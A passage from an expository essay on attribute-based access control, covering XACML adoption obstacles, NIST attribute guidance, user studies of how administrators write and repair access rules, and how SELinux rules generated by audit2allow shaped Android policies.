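In April 2016, William Fisher of NIST, the lead author of the practice guide, asked the XACML committee what his laboratory could do to speed up adoption in business. He thought that one obstacle was a lack of detailed instructions for connecting the components. Martin Smith replied on the committee's mailing list that they should first agree on what the problem was, and proposed seven obstacles:

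- There was no well-documented business case for ABAC, preferably with measurements from before and after.
- The finance chiefs, lawyers and privacy officers who set company policy did not understand the need to write it as unambiguous if-then statements, or did not take part.
- The people who ran authoritative sources of attributes had no incentive to make their data available for access control.
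- No standard covered how to identify and retrieve the attributes of a file or other resource.
- No institution or process existed for agreeing on definitions across organizations, such as who is a "physician" or what is a "medical record".
- Raw XACML was so unapproachable that companies depended on vendors' tools to write rules.
- Without a recognized architecture, companies bought customized systems that were very expensive and could not work with one another.

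NIST's guide partly addressed the architecture problem. A language model that writes policies could help with XACML's syntax, and perhaps with turning a lawyer's prose into if-then statements, but it could not give a personnel department an incentive to share its records.

Hal Lockhart, the committee's co-chair, agreed with most of the list but not with the demand for shared definitions. He wrote in *NCCOE discussion and impediments (to XACML and ABAC adoption)* that "this is not going to happen". He thought nobody would adopt a scheme that required such definitions first, and that for the foreseeable future "policies are local with rare exceptions".

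This is a serious objection to the government's programme, because sharing between organizations requires matching definitions. If the visiting orthopedist's employer records her as "attending, ortho", the hospital's rule for "orthopedic surgeon" won't apply to her. SP 800-162 offers two remedies, common names or a table of equivalent terms. Tables are easy to start with, since two hospitals can agree on one by themselves. But 50 hospitals that all exchange staff would need up to 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 tables. A common dictionary would need only 50 translations, one for each hospital, but all 50 would have to accept it, and Lockhart thought they wouldn't. He was probably right about organizations in general, though a small group with a strong reason to cooperate might manage it.

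Lockhart also suggested a way to make the missing business case. People usually compare ABAC with lists or roles, he wrote, but by far the most common form of access control is ordinary program code inside each application. Compared with that, he argued, the greatest benefit of a separate policy is that someone can find out what the policy is. This benefit is more modest than secure sharing between strangers, but a company could get it without asking any other organization for data.

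### Who supplies the attributes

Even inside one organization, different people manage the facts that an access rule depends on. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a security office is responsible for clearances and a personnel department for names. Whoever creates a document usually assigns its attributes, often for reasons that have nothing to do with security. Nobody administers the time of day or the current threat level, so the system has to detect them.

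If an access list lets the wrong person in, the mistake is clearly the document owner's. With ABAC, the owner also depends on the people who write the policy and on every office that supplies an attribute. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a formal trust model, and agreements with each responsible organization about liability for unwarranted access.

Smith did not say why the people who run attribute sources lacked an incentive, but the reasons are easy to guess. A hospital's personnel department keeps job titles mainly to pay people, so a title that is two weeks out of date does little harm. Once the title also determines who may open a patient's record, the department has to correct it immediately, keep the database running at night and protect it from tampering. It may also be blamed when the wrong person reads a record, though the benefit goes to the department that owns the records.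 The incentive is even weaker across organizations, because the orthopedist's employer would do all this for a hospital in another state and would also disclose personal data about its staff.

NIST's 2019 guide on attributes, SP 800-205 by Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, sets out what such a supplier would have to provide and divides the quality of attributes into five areas.

Preparation means deciding which attributes the rules need, which values each attribute may take and who is responsible for each attribute. If the hospital has a rule about specialties, every doctor's record must include a specialty from an agreed list.

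Veracity covers whether a value is true and whether the hospital should believe its source. An organization might dispute a credit score and still be sure that it came from the credit agency. The guide outlines three levels of confidence. Information that people report about themselves ranks lowest, information from an authenticated source ranks higher, and the highest level requires something like the original source or a supplier bound by a service agreement. A record from the board that certified the orthopedist would therefore count for much more than her own statement that she is a surgeon.

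Security means protecting attributes from tampering and disclosure, both in the database and on the way to the decision point. Hu and colleagues suggest encrypting and signing attributes in transit and logging every change to a stored value.

Readiness requires the supplier to refresh attribute values often enough, keep backups and provide recent copies for when the original source is unreachable. A value that changes while the decision point is handling a request could produce a wrong decision, so Hu and colleagues suggest delaying such changes until the request is finished.

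Managing attributes includes keeping data about them. In one example, Joe Smith's record shows that his details came from a federal jobs website, that he reported them himself, and when they were last updated. Such details may be good enough for a request for public information, but not for access to a sensitive system. An access rule could therefore require more confidence in the attributes for more sensitive files.

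These requirements are sensible, but each adds work for the supplier. The guide sets no universal standard, so two organizations that want to exchange attributes would still have to negotiate how much confidence is enough.

### Nineteen years at Sandia

ABAC has lasted where one organization controlled both the facts and the files. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, must by law restrict classified information to people who need to know it. *Lessons Learned from Eight Years of Need-to-Know* (Byrnes, 2019) reports that Sandia's attribute-based system had processed tens of millions of requests since 2000. Its rules are logical expressions that connect a kind of data with a group. In Byrnes's example, if a vehicle's make is Ford and its type is truck, the Ford truck group gets access.

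Sandia had a legal duty, a single employer and almost two decades, but its system still caused trouble. Attribute-based access control was supposed to let the people who understand the data state their policy directly, but the process for building rules was so cumbersome that IT staff took over the work. Eventually everyone assumed that IT "owned" the rules. Complex expressions also made the outcomes hard to explain. Byrnes wanted the replacement system to let the business owners maintain the rules themselves, in a spreadsheet or simple text format.

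Sandia also had trouble with its attributes, all of which it copied into one central repository to speed up access decisions. At first, people had to wait overnight or longer to reach new data, though Sandia later cut the delay to a few hours. Staff could also change an attribute in either the original system or the repository, and over the years the two stopped matching. Byrnes concludes that attributes must stay in their source systems, but Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn suggest that using fewer sources may improve performance and simplify security. Both positions are reasonable, because a central copy becomes outdated, while a rule that depends on six live systems fails when one of them is down. Byrnes also lists older data with no attributes as a problem that remained unsolved.

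### Microsoft's Conditional Access and Google's BeyondCorp

A fair objection to calling the forecast a failure is that rules over attributes did spread, but inside products that people seldom call ABAC. Conditional Access, part of Microsoft's identity service, lets a company's administrator write if-then rules for signing in to an application, such as blocking sign-ins from certain countries or requiring a second login step on devices the company doesn't manage. Google's BeyondCorp, which Google built for its own employees and began to describe publicly in 2014, bases access to internal applications on the user and the state of the device instead of on whether the device is inside the office network. Both fit NIST's definition of ABAC.

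Neither company faced most of Smith's obstacles. Microsoft already runs the directory with the customer's accounts, often manages the laptops too, and controls the sign-in page where it enforces the rule. It can define "compliant device" by itself. Google had its own staff records and device inventory, and put a gateway in front of its applications so that each one did not need its own enforcement point. Fisher and colleagues mention such a gateway as an option in the practice guide, but they chose an enforcement point tightly connected to SharePoint because it allowed finer control.

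These products mostly give up that finer control. A rule at the sign-in page can keep a nurse with an unmanaged laptop out of the records program. The rule has no information about which ward a patient is on, so once she is in, the program has to decide which records she may open, and it may well use roles for that. If one condition at sign-in is enough to count as ABAC, Gartner's 70% may not have been far off. But Gartner predicted that ABAC would be the dominant way of protecting critical assets, and a company that uses attributes to check the laptop but roles to control access to patient records has not reached that point.

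## How administrators write, change and repair access rules

A company that checks laptops at the sign-in page still needs people to decide who may open which records, and to change the rules when staff move or a legitimate request fails. Several research groups have interviewed these people or set them tasks. Hardly any of the systems they studied were attribute-based. Most were door locks, shared folders and web servers, so the findings are mainly about access control in general. Attributes would ease some of the problems the researchers found and worsen others.

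### Policy makers and policy implementers

*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports on 11 interviews with 13 people who managed access at two universities and three non-profit organizations. Eight interviews were about physical access, such as keys and swipe cards, and three were about file systems.

Bauer and colleagues distinguish policy makers from policy implementers. A policy maker has the authority to decide who should have access and at least some of the knowledge to do it well. A policy implementer can view and change the rules in the system, and turns the maker's intended policy into the implemented policy. In the hospital, the head nurse of ward 7 would be a policy maker and the clerk who edits the access lists would be an implementer. Someone who sets the permissions on their own files is both, but in these organizations the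 two were typically different people. As a result, the makers couldn't see the implemented rules, and the implementers didn't know whether those rules were right.

Two administrators, whom Bauer and colleagues call Beth and Sara, had to ask an implementer for the list of people who could open each door. Occasionally they found someone who shouldn't have been on it, which Sara attributed to a "slip of the finger". Another administrator, David, sent lists to all his policy makers every month so that they could catch such mistakes. Beth and Sara also received regular lists, but reviewed them only once or twice a year. Kevin, who managed doors for a university department, had a system that couldn't list everyone with access to a room. A few times a year, a policy maker would see an unwelcome person in a room and email Kevin to ask whether that person was allowed in.

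Six of the 13 administrators described cases in which nobody had told them about a staff change. Ralf, the network administrator of a non-profit with about 1,200 employees, tried to close accounts as soon as people left, but departments complained because they had already given the accounts to the replacements. Bauer and colleagues cite a costlier case at the bank Société Générale, where an employee moved from monitoring trades to making them and kept the access from his old job. The bank reported a loss of $7.2 billion in 2008.

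Shared management made it harder to know what the policy was. Eleven of the 13 administrators had at least one colleague who could change the same rules. Ralf told his coworkers to report every change to him, and he was the only one who understood how the firewall, file and other rules worked together. He said his memory was the organization's most complete documentation. Fred, who managed a university file system with about ten colleagues, had given up on knowing the current policy. He only checked that each request fit the university's fairly loose general rules. Henry, who ran a campus-wide card system, made sure that exactly one group controlled each door and refused when a department asked to share control of one.

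None of the implementers liked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. Ralf gave each project group a folder that all its members could open. Sometimes two members wanted to hide a file from the others, so he had to make a folder for just those two and remember that it existed. David refused to put any exceptions in his system, so the security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms. The electronic policy stayed simple, but an auditor who read only that policy would have been wrong about who could enter.

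Thirteen people recruited through existing contacts are not enough to show how common these problems are, and none of them worked for a business or a very large organization. The distinction between makers and implementers is still convincing because it follows from how organizations divide the work.

Bauer and colleagues suggest giving policy makers direct control over their own part of the policy. They had some evidence from an earlier experiment that this helps. *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008) compared the access that office workers wanted to give with the access they actually set up. The office workers implemented their ideal policies more accurately and securely with a smartphone system than with keys. An office door is a simple case, though, because its owner usually knows who should be able to open it.

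### How people state a policy

Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2009), in *Escape From the Matrix*, interviewed 12 professors in a computer science department that was rewriting its software for handling faculty job applications. In interviews of 20 to 30 minutes each, they asked the professors who should see what. The professors had years of experience with hiring and presumably understood basic security.

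Most formal policy languages are built around roles, actions and resources, as in "faculty may read reference letters". Most of the professors stated four to six rules of this kind, but they also said much that was harder to put in that form. Nine of the 12 used analogies, such as treating technical staff like graduate students because some of the staff were graduate students. Half gave rules of the form "whatever access this role needs to do this task", where the task could be as vague as fixing a problem. This is the principle of least privilege, but a decision point can't evaluate it until somebody works out what the task requires. One professor wanted a role to have more access than one group and less than another, but couldn't say what the difference should be.

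The professors also overlooked cases. Only four mentioned that people's roles overlap or change over time. A graduate student who applies for a job in the department could read the competitors' files, and an applicant who gets the job could later read the letters and comments about their own application. One attribute rule would prevent the second problem for letters:

```
deny read if letter.applicant = user.id
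```

The rule is easy to write, but someone has to think of it first. Only one of the 12 professors worked through the policy systematically, role by role. Fisler and Krishnamurthi write that the professors' original statements would have produced "a dozen underspecified, self-contradictory, and mutually inconsistent policies", and that some of the problems remained after they asked further questions.

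They also warn against deriving access from the organization chart. Executive staff ranked above secretaries, but the secretaries had more need to see the applications. Postdoctoral researchers ranked above graduate students, but many were looking for jobs themselves and shouldn't have seen information about their competitors. This matters for attributes in particular, because a personnel database records a researcher's rank, but the rule depends on whether the researcher is applying for jobs, which probably no database records.

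The evidence comes from one department, and the interviewers came from the same academic community as the people they interviewed. The professors knew that the developers and the department would decide the final policy, so they may have been less thorough than someone solely responsible for it. But they were experts in both the task and the technology, so people with less experience would probably not do better.

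### When two rules conflict

Administrators who know exactly what the policy should be can still write the wrong rules. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) tested how much such errors depend on the way a system resolves conflicts between rules.

In one task, a teaching assistant called Jana needs to edit a handout. She belongs to two groups, one that is allowed to open the file and one that is denied access. Adding a rule that gives Jana access, the obvious solution, doesn't work in the Windows file system, because a denial takes precedence when the rules cover the same file but different people or groups. Whoever manages the rules has to remove the group's denial, which may affect other members, or remove Jana from the group, which may affect her access to other files.

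Reeder and colleagues proposed resolving conflicts between rules by applying the more specific one, so a rule about Jana overrides a rule about her group. If neither rule is more specific, the denial applies. They recruited 54 students from technical subjects, none of whom had been a system administrator, and divided them into three groups of 18. One group used the normal Windows permissions window. Another used a grid that showed in colour what each person could actually do with each file, but kept the Windows method of resolving conflicts. The third used the grid with the new method.

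The participants managed a simulated file server for a music department, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Reeder and colleagues counted a task as wrong if the final permissions didn't match the goal or the participant had made unnecessary changes. The table gives the error rates for the six tasks that tested conflicts.

| Task | Goal | Windows window, Windows method | Grid, Windows method | Grid, specific rule wins |
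|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | Give one person access despite a group's denial | 56% | 89% | 11% |
| Pablo | Same as Jana, with other people and files | 61% | 78% | 28% |
| Charles | Add a person to a group that lacks access, but keep his own access | 100% | 94% | 44% |
| Kent | The reverse of Charles: the group's denial should win | 22% | 12% | 50% |
| Lance | Keep a person out of a folder although his group may read a file in it | 100% | 61% | 6% |
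| Adria | The reverse of Lance: access should remain | 61% | 17% | 39% |
| All six | | 66.7% | 58.3% | 29.6% |

The grid alone reduced the overall error rate by about 8 percentage points, and the new method reduced it by another 29 points. On the Jana task, participants did worse with the grid than with the ordinary window when the Windows method was in force. They could see that Jana had no access, but clicking the red square to allow access didn't turn it green.

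The new method did badly on the Kent task, where half the participants failed to make the group's denial override a person's own access. This kind of error is more dangerous than the one in Jana's case, because Jana will complain if she still can't edit the handout, but someone who keeps too much access has no reason to report it.

Reeder and colleagues designed both the method and the tasks, although they balanced the tasks so that neither method had an advantage overall. They didn't know how often each kind of task comes up in real work. If most real conflicts are like Kent's, the Windows method may be better. The participants had ten minutes of training, which didn't cover exactly how each method resolves conflicts, so experienced administrators would probably make fewer mistakes. But many people who set file permissions at work have had no more training than these students.

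The new method would probably not help much with ABAC. Jana is a member of her group, so a rule about her is clearly more specific than a rule about the group. But neither the hospital's ward rule nor its staff-privacy rule is a special case of the other, so the denial would win under this method, as it does under XACML's deny-overrides algorithm.

### What employees do without access

The people who need access also influence how well a policy works. *How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company about their experience with its security rules. Bartsch's doctoral thesis, *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (2012), gives the details. Seventy-five of the 118 employees mentioned problems with access to the company's systems or to websites.

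Employees often got around the restrictions. Bartsch counted 58 mentions of this, including 21 of password sharing and 12 of sending a document by email or on a disc instead of having the permissions changed. Others used their own phones or computers, and one moved a document to a public folder. One employee said that getting access could take months and that teams therefore told people to use somebody else's account.

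Anyone who borrows a colleague's password can open everything the colleague can, and the log records the colleague instead of the borrower. An audit of the policy wouldn't reveal this, because the rules haven't changed. Bartsch reports that these employees generally followed the rules and felt uneasy about breaking them. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, who also analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational, use the term "shadow security" for such behaviour, in which employees who care about security but think they can't comply with the official policy create an alternative that fits their work.

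The people who approved access requests often had little basis for deciding. Some said they had no general policy on who should get access. One described employees who came in with a form, said somebody had told them they needed access, and got a signature.

Bartsch compared two ways of handling these requests. For the company's shared folders, employees filled in a form that needed approval from their line manager and the person responsible for the folder. For SharePoint sites, they clicked a link that emailed the person in charge of the site, who could make the change directly. He counted 59 mentions of problems with the procedure for shared folders and 29 for SharePoint. Problems with the decisions themselves were mentioned 9 times for shared folders and 23 times for SharePoint. Local decisions seem to be faster but worse, because the people making them often lack training.

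Bartsch warns that the counts aren't representative, since the employees may have selected themselves for the interviews and all worked for one company. He also classified the statements himself. The counts are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. Besides quicker procedures, Bartsch and Sasse recommend that companies give guidance on breaking the rules, including on sharing passwords. Some security departments would find this hard to accept, but banning password sharing hadn't stopped it.

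### From a denial to an overly broad grant

If an employee does report a refusal, an administrator has to find the cause and fix it. Xu and colleagues found in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) that many administrators did this by trial and error and ended up granting too much access. They argue that a fundamental reason is the poor information in error messages. According to Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, 38.1% of the cases in that study ended in an insecure change.

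The cases came from administrators' online forums and mailing lists. People seldom post about problems they can solve quickly, so the share of unsafe fixes among all repairs may well be lower. But administrators who never ask for help may also never learn that their fix was unsafe.

Shen and colleagues describe a real repair on vsftpd, a program that lets people download files from a server. A user couldn't download a video, and the log contained only the file's name and the message "Permission Denied".

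The administrator first changed the file's permissions to 777, which lets every account on the machine read, change and run the file. The download still failed. The administrator then made the user the owner of the file, which didn't help either. Next, the administrator removed the list that restricted who could log in to the server, but the download failed again.

The actual cause was a setting called `deny_file`, which blocks files whose names match a certain pattern. The video's name matched, so the safe repair was to change the pattern. By then, the administrator had opened the file to every account on the machine and the server to every user. Neither change helped make the video available, and both stayed in force unless the administrator remembered to undo them.

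Administrators can also grant too much access when they know why a request was denied. In *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, a volunteer called Alice needs a folder of applications from 2021 on a web server. She can't open it because only the group "staff" may open the folder above it. The safest fix is a new rule for the 2021 folder that names Alice. Giving her access to the whole applications folder is easier, because a rule for that folder already exists. If it holds ten years of applications, she can then open nine years of applications she doesn't need. The administrator could also add her to "staff", which gives her access to whatever else that group can open. In another case with the same web server software, Apache, the most popular answer on a forum was to turn off access control completely.

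All of these fixes would satisfy Alice. Shen and colleagues point out that users report refusals but rarely notice or complain about excess access. Administrators therefore hear about rules that are too strict and repair them, but a rule that is too loose can stay in place for years. Even if administrators made both mistakes equally often, the policy would gradually become looser.

Better log messages seem to help administrators a great deal. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that, with the default settings, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where a program could refuse access produced no log message. They built a tool that helps developers add the missing messages and details, and tested the improved messages with 32 administrators on six real problems. The administrators made 27 insecure repairs with the original messages and one with the improved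 messages, which also let them find the cause in about a third as long.

Their other tool, Multiview, tries out changes in a copy of the system and repeats the refused request after each one. It then reports several minimal changes that would work, and who else would gain access under each. Twenty people, 11 professionals and nine graduate students, worked on five real problems. The share of insecure repairs fell from 44.0% without the tool to 2.0% with it. The 44.0% is close to the 38.1% from the forums, which makes it less likely that the forum cases were very untypical.

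In both experiments, the researchers tested their own tools on problems they had chosen, so the benefit in daily work may be smaller. In a separate test, Multiview failed to diagnose 23 of 112 real problems. It can show that one change gives access to a single year and another to all ten, but the administrator still has to find out from a policy maker that Alice needs only 2021, because that is part of the intended policy.

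Nobody seems to have repeated the count of insecure repairs since 2017. The Internet Society more recently presented an analysis of posts about cloud services on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Authentication and access control were the most common difficulty, and mistakes there caused failures in other areas such as networking and deployment. The analysis confirms that people still struggle with access rules, but it doesn't show whether they still repair them as badly. Many administrators now ask a language model instead of a forum, so the 2017 figure may now be too high or too low.

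### What attributes would change

The closest thing to ABAC in these studies is Henry's card system, which was connected to the university registrar's records. People automatically got access to the university's shared facilities when they joined and lost it when they left. Henry's department no longer had to wait for anyone to report a departure, and departmental administrators such as Tony could concentrate on their own labs. Four of the people Bauer and colleagues interviewed praised such connections, and three others were trying to get information faster from their personnel or accounting departments.

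Attributes can also preserve the reason for a permission. Bauer and colleagues compare the rule "John can access the lab" with two statements, that John is a student and that students can access the lab. An implementer who finds the first rule five years later can't tell whether it is still right. With the second version, John's access ends when the registrar records that he has graduated.

But people notice mistakes in the records that a decision point would miss. When somebody asked for access to a folder, Fred looked up its owner in the file system and required that person's approval. Fairly often, the recorded owner had left the university, so Fred emailed an administrative assistant to ask who had taken over. Under an attribute rule that required the owner's approval, the request would have waited for someone who no longer worked there.

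Attributes could also make a careless repair more damaging. During his interview, Ralf took a call about an employee who was filling in for someone in another department and couldn't log in to that person's computer. He could make a temporary exception for that one computer. In an attribute-based system, the quickest fix might be to change the employee's department in the directory. She would then gain access to everything the rules allow the new department, in every program that uses the directory, and might lose access to her own files. Changing the rule instead would affect everyone who matches it.

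A refusal would also be harder to diagnose, because more facts could have caused it. Shen and colleagues found a small version of this problem in Apache, which wrote the same log message whether it had refused a request because of the user's network address, the type of request or a setting in the server's environment. In the hospital, the cause could be the nurse's ward, the patient's ward, the rota or the staff-privacy rule, and three different offices might have to check their records before anyone could safely fix the problem.

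## SELinux and Android: rules generated from logs of denied actions

SELinux, an access control system for Linux, logs most denied actions in enough detail for a small program to write a rule allowing them. An administrator can therefore add the rule without understanding why the action was denied. People have generated rules this way for about two decades, first on servers and desktops and later while developing Android phones, so there is a long record of how such rules work in practice.

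### Labels, rules and denials

The US National Security Agency originally developed SELinux, which is a close relative of ABAC. Every process (a running program) has a label, and so does every file, network socket and device. A rule states what processes with one label may do to objects with another. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *SEPAL*, give this example from Android:

```
allow untrusted_app app_data_file:file { open read };
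```

Android gives user-installed apps the label `untrusted_app`, and a rule lets them open and read files labeled `app_data_file`. The enforcement points are hooks in the Linux kernel, which intercept each sensitive operation and check whether SELinux allows it. SELinux denies anything that no rule allows, even to a process running as root, the account that can normally do everything. The policy on the running system contains only permissions, so its rules can't conflict and nobody has to choose a combining algorithm.

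A label is in effect a single attribute, but a rule like this one names both labels and can't compare values. To express the ward rule, the hospital would need a separate rule for each ward, with one label for that ward's nurses and another for its records. Linux programs also use many files and devices, so policies get long. In *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild*, Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015) counted 102,645 permission rules for a minimal desktop installation of Fedora, a widely used version of Linux.

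When SELinux refuses an operation, it writes an entry like this one, shortened here, to a log:

```
avc: denied { read } comm="dhcpcd" name="tzdata"
  scontext=u:r:dhcp:s0
  tcontext=u:object_r:system_data_file:s0  tclass=file
```

The program `dhcpcd`, which obtains a network address for the phone, tried to read a file of time-zone data. The process had the label `dhcp`, the file had the label `system_data_file`, and no rule allowed processes with the first label to read files with the second.

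### From a strict policy to a targeted one

Fedora first included SELinux in 2004, with a strict policy that tried to give every program only the access it needed. But people use Linux in too many ways for one set of rules to anticipate. If someone kept a website in an unusual folder, for example, the files could have the wrong label, and SELinux would stop the web server from reading them. By the end of that year, Fedora had changed its default to a targeted policy, which confined selected services and left most other programs alone. *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) reports that SELinux still usually confined system services and left most of the users' own processes unconfined.

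Many administrators switched SELinux off. A program such as a web server would fail even though its ordinary file permissions were correct, and finding the cause meant learning about SELinux's labels. One command turned off enforcement for the whole machine, and the program worked again. SELinux's defenders replied that the complexity was already there in Linux, and that ordinary users were never supposed to write the rules. That is a fair defence of the design, but it didn't help administrators fix the programs SELinux had blocked.

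### How audit2allow writes a rule

A tool called audit2allow offered a less drastic way out. It reads the log and turns each denial into a rule that would have prevented it. For the time-zone file, it would produce this:

```
allow dhcp system_data_file:file read;
```

Once the administrator adds this rule to the policy, `dhcpcd` can read the file. But the permission is permanent, and it covers every file with the same label. On Android, `system_data_file` is the default label for everything in the `/data` folder, so a program that needed the time zone gets read access to a large part of the phone's stored data. It would be better to create a new label for the time-zone files and write a rule for that label alone, but the tool only uses labels that already exist.

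audit2allow also cannot determine whether the program should have had access. `dhcpcd` might need the time zone to write correct times in its own records, or it might be opening a file it doesn't need because of a programmer's mistake. An attacker might also have taken control of `dhcpcd` through a malformed network message and be searching `/data` for something to steal. All three would produce a denial with the same labels and action, so audit2allow would generate the same rule, which in the last case would remove the protection that had just stopped an attack.

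Telling the three cases apart requires knowing the purpose of `dhcpcd`, which the log doesn't record. Someone who knows the program therefore has to read the proposed rule and decide whether it makes sense. Trial-and-error repair has the same weakness, but it at least requires the administrator to think of each change.

A program often stops at its first denied action, so the log doesn't show what other permissions it needs. To find them all at once, administrators run SELinux in permissive mode, which logs the actions the policy would deny but allows them. A malicious program can then do damage while the administrator is still collecting denials to write the policy.

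### Schreuders and colleagues' test with 39 people

Schreuders and colleagues tested whether people could confine programs with SELinux, AppArmor and the researchers' own system, FBAC-LSM. For SELinux, participants generated a skeleton policy in a graphical tool, ran the program, added rules with audit2allow and other commands, and then edited a file to switch on enforcement. AppArmor identifies files by location instead of by label. It also monitors the program as it runs, but then prompts the user to allow or deny each recorded action. With FBAC-LSM, before the program has run, the user picks a description of its purpose, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and fills in details such as the download folder.

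The participants were mainly information technology students and members of a Linux user group and a security association. Of the 46 who started, 39 finished. Each used all three systems, in random order, to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris game. The game was a simulated Trojan horse that tried to read passwords, change system files and open network connections. Schreuders and colleagues warned the participants that the game came from an untrustworthy website. Afterwards, the researchers checked whether the programs still worked and what each one could still access.

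| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability rating, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Average time spent | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Participants with an enforced policy for Opera | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Enforced policies under which Opera still ran | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Participants with an enforced policy for the game | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
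| Machines on which the game could read the password file | 9 of 9 | 28 of 38 | 9 of 39 |

The SELinux results cover fewer participants because of technical problems. Seven virtual machines froze at startup, apparently because of rules the participants had written. Fedora also came with a policy for the game that did nothing against the Trojan but blocked new policies. Schreuders and colleagues, like most participants, overlooked the error message because it was so obscure, and they had to discard 22 results for the game.

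The AppArmor results are better evidence about generated rules, because most participants finished a policy. Eleven of the 38 machines had no enforced policy for the Tetris game, so at least 17 of the 27 people who did enforce one had let the game read the system's password file. AppArmor had asked them about the game's actions, but some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains the short times. Security professionals and Linux administrators were among those who noticed nothing suspicious.

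Opera did nothing malicious while AppArmor recorded its behaviour, and the enforced AppArmor policies were slightly tighter than the FBAC-LSM ones, though many of the AppArmor policies stopped the browser from working. Learning rules from behaviour is therefore much safer when the program is known not to be acting maliciously during the recording. FBAC-LSM did better with the Trojan because a game's description doesn't include reading passwords, regardless of what the game does when it runs.

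The comparison's setup favours FBAC-LSM in some ways, because FBAC-LSM's developers ran the test, although they hid this from the participants, and ordinary users were never SELinux's intended policy writers. Basing a policy on an application's purpose also moves some of the work to whoever writes the purpose descriptions. The "Web Browser" description mistakenly gave access to another browser's private files, and at least 34 of the 35 enforced policies for Opera allowed that access.

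### Android's mandatory policy

Fedora backed away from confining everything, but Android eventually did it. Android 4.3 only logged violations, and 4.4 enforced the rules for four system processes, according to Smalley (2014), who helped bring SELinux to Android. Reshetova and colleagues report that Android 5.0 required enforcement for every process.

*An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) examined 16,100 changes to Google's policy between 2012 and 2018. Since one rule can cover many labels, the study also counted individual permissions, each of which lets one kind of process do one thing to one kind of object. In 2013, a Google engineer made all processes "unconfined". The number of rules fell from about 1,000 to 200, which on its own would suggest a stricter policy, but the number of individual permissions rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000.

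Google's engineer explained that the change would prevent denials and that Google would tighten the rules over time. Over about a year and a half, engineers added specific rules for what each program needed and then removed parts of the general permission, until Android 6.0 no longer used it.

Google had several advantages over a Fedora administrator. It controlled the core programs as well as the policy, so it could change a program that needed too much access. After the Stagefright vulnerability of 2015, which let attackers take over Android's media software with a crafted file, Google split that software into several services with fewer permissions each. Google also made all the major policy changes itself, so the phones' owners didn't have to write any rules. Each hour of expert work could benefit a huge number of phones, though a mistake could affect just as many. The effort seems to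 have worked. Yu and colleagues cite research that found the official policy in Android 8 could block almost half of kernel bugs.

Phone makers still need rules for their own hardware and software. To limit what they can add, Google writes `neverallow` rules, which make the policy fail to compile if it grants a forbidden permission. One of them prevents every process except `init`, which starts the system, from changing certain security settings. Since Android 5.1, Google has not allowed manufacturers to alter its `neverallow` rules, and its compatibility tests check finished phones against them. If a developer adds a forbidden rule that audit2allow proposed, they get an error instead of a phone that works but is insecure.

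These prohibitions only block the rules that someone thought to forbid. Im and colleagues calculated that Google's permissions and prohibitions together covered 3% of all possible individual permissions in November 2018. SELinux refuses the other 97% by default, but a manufacturer could add a rule allowing any of them without breaking a prohibition.

### The rules that phone makers added

Many manufacturers had little experience with SELinux when Android 5.0 required them to write complete policies. Reshetova and colleagues compared the policies on eight phones with Google's, which had 4,096 permission rules. The manufacturers had added between 652 and 11,825 more. Several relied heavily on default labels, which Reshetova and colleagues think may come from using audit2allow, a tool that turns logged denials into rules. They also found rules that had no effect. For example, one phone's policy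 gave ordinary apps permission to open and execute a file belonging to a protected part of the system, but lacked another rule the apps needed to run it. A person designing a policy would be unlikely to leave the permissions incomplete in this way, but a tool that converts denials one at a time could easily do so.

Yu and colleagues did a much larger count, covering 774 system images from 72 manufacturers. They trained a classifier on what Google's own policy allows and forbids, and used it to flag added permissions that looked risky or unnecessary. The flagged share rose from 5.1% in Android 5 to 12.9% in Android 6, fell to 7.8% in Android 7, and rose to 10.3% in Android 8. For Android 9, released in 2018, they report both 17.8% and 19.7%.

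The classifier makes mistakes, so these shares are estimates. When Yu and colleagues checked 368 flagged permissions on one Huawei phone by hand, they confirmed 283 as unnecessary and too broad, found 40 to be false alarms and couldn't decide about most of the rest. Even if a quarter of all the flags were wrong, the share would have risen sharply after Android 7. Yu and colleagues suggest that Android 8 made the problem worse by requiring manufacturers to maintain separate rules for their hardware.

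Nearly half of the flagged permissions on the Huawei phone came from one mistake. A developer had put the infrared service in the group of audio services, so it inherited all their permissions. Other manufacturers shipped test rules in finished phones or kept rules that Google had deleted. One rule let every process read certain links belonging to every other process. Yu and colleagues think its writer may simply have accepted audit2allow's output.

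An unnecessary permission is often harmless until another protection fails. For example, a rule on an ASUS phone let ordinary apps contact the service that sets the screen lock. Yu and colleagues copied this rule to an emulator and changed the lock password from an app, but only by also exploiting a separate vulnerability to get past the service's own check.

They reported problems to seven manufacturers, and four confirmed them. The manufacturers removed some rules but kept others because removing them might break something, and sometimes even their own developers didn't know why a rule was there. This is particularly likely with generated rules, since nobody had to give a reason for them. Overlapping rules also make removal harder. In Google's policy, Im and colleagues found one permission that 23 different rules granted, so deleting any one of those rules would have left the permission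 in place.

### EASEAndroid: learning from 1.3 million logs

*EASEAndroid*, a system Wang presented in 2015, tried to generate better rules by separating denied actions that were legitimate from those that were attacks. It used 1.3 million logs from phones that ran Android 4.3 in 2014. Removing duplicates and merging similar entries left 3,530 patterns, each describing a particular program trying to perform a particular action on a particular object.

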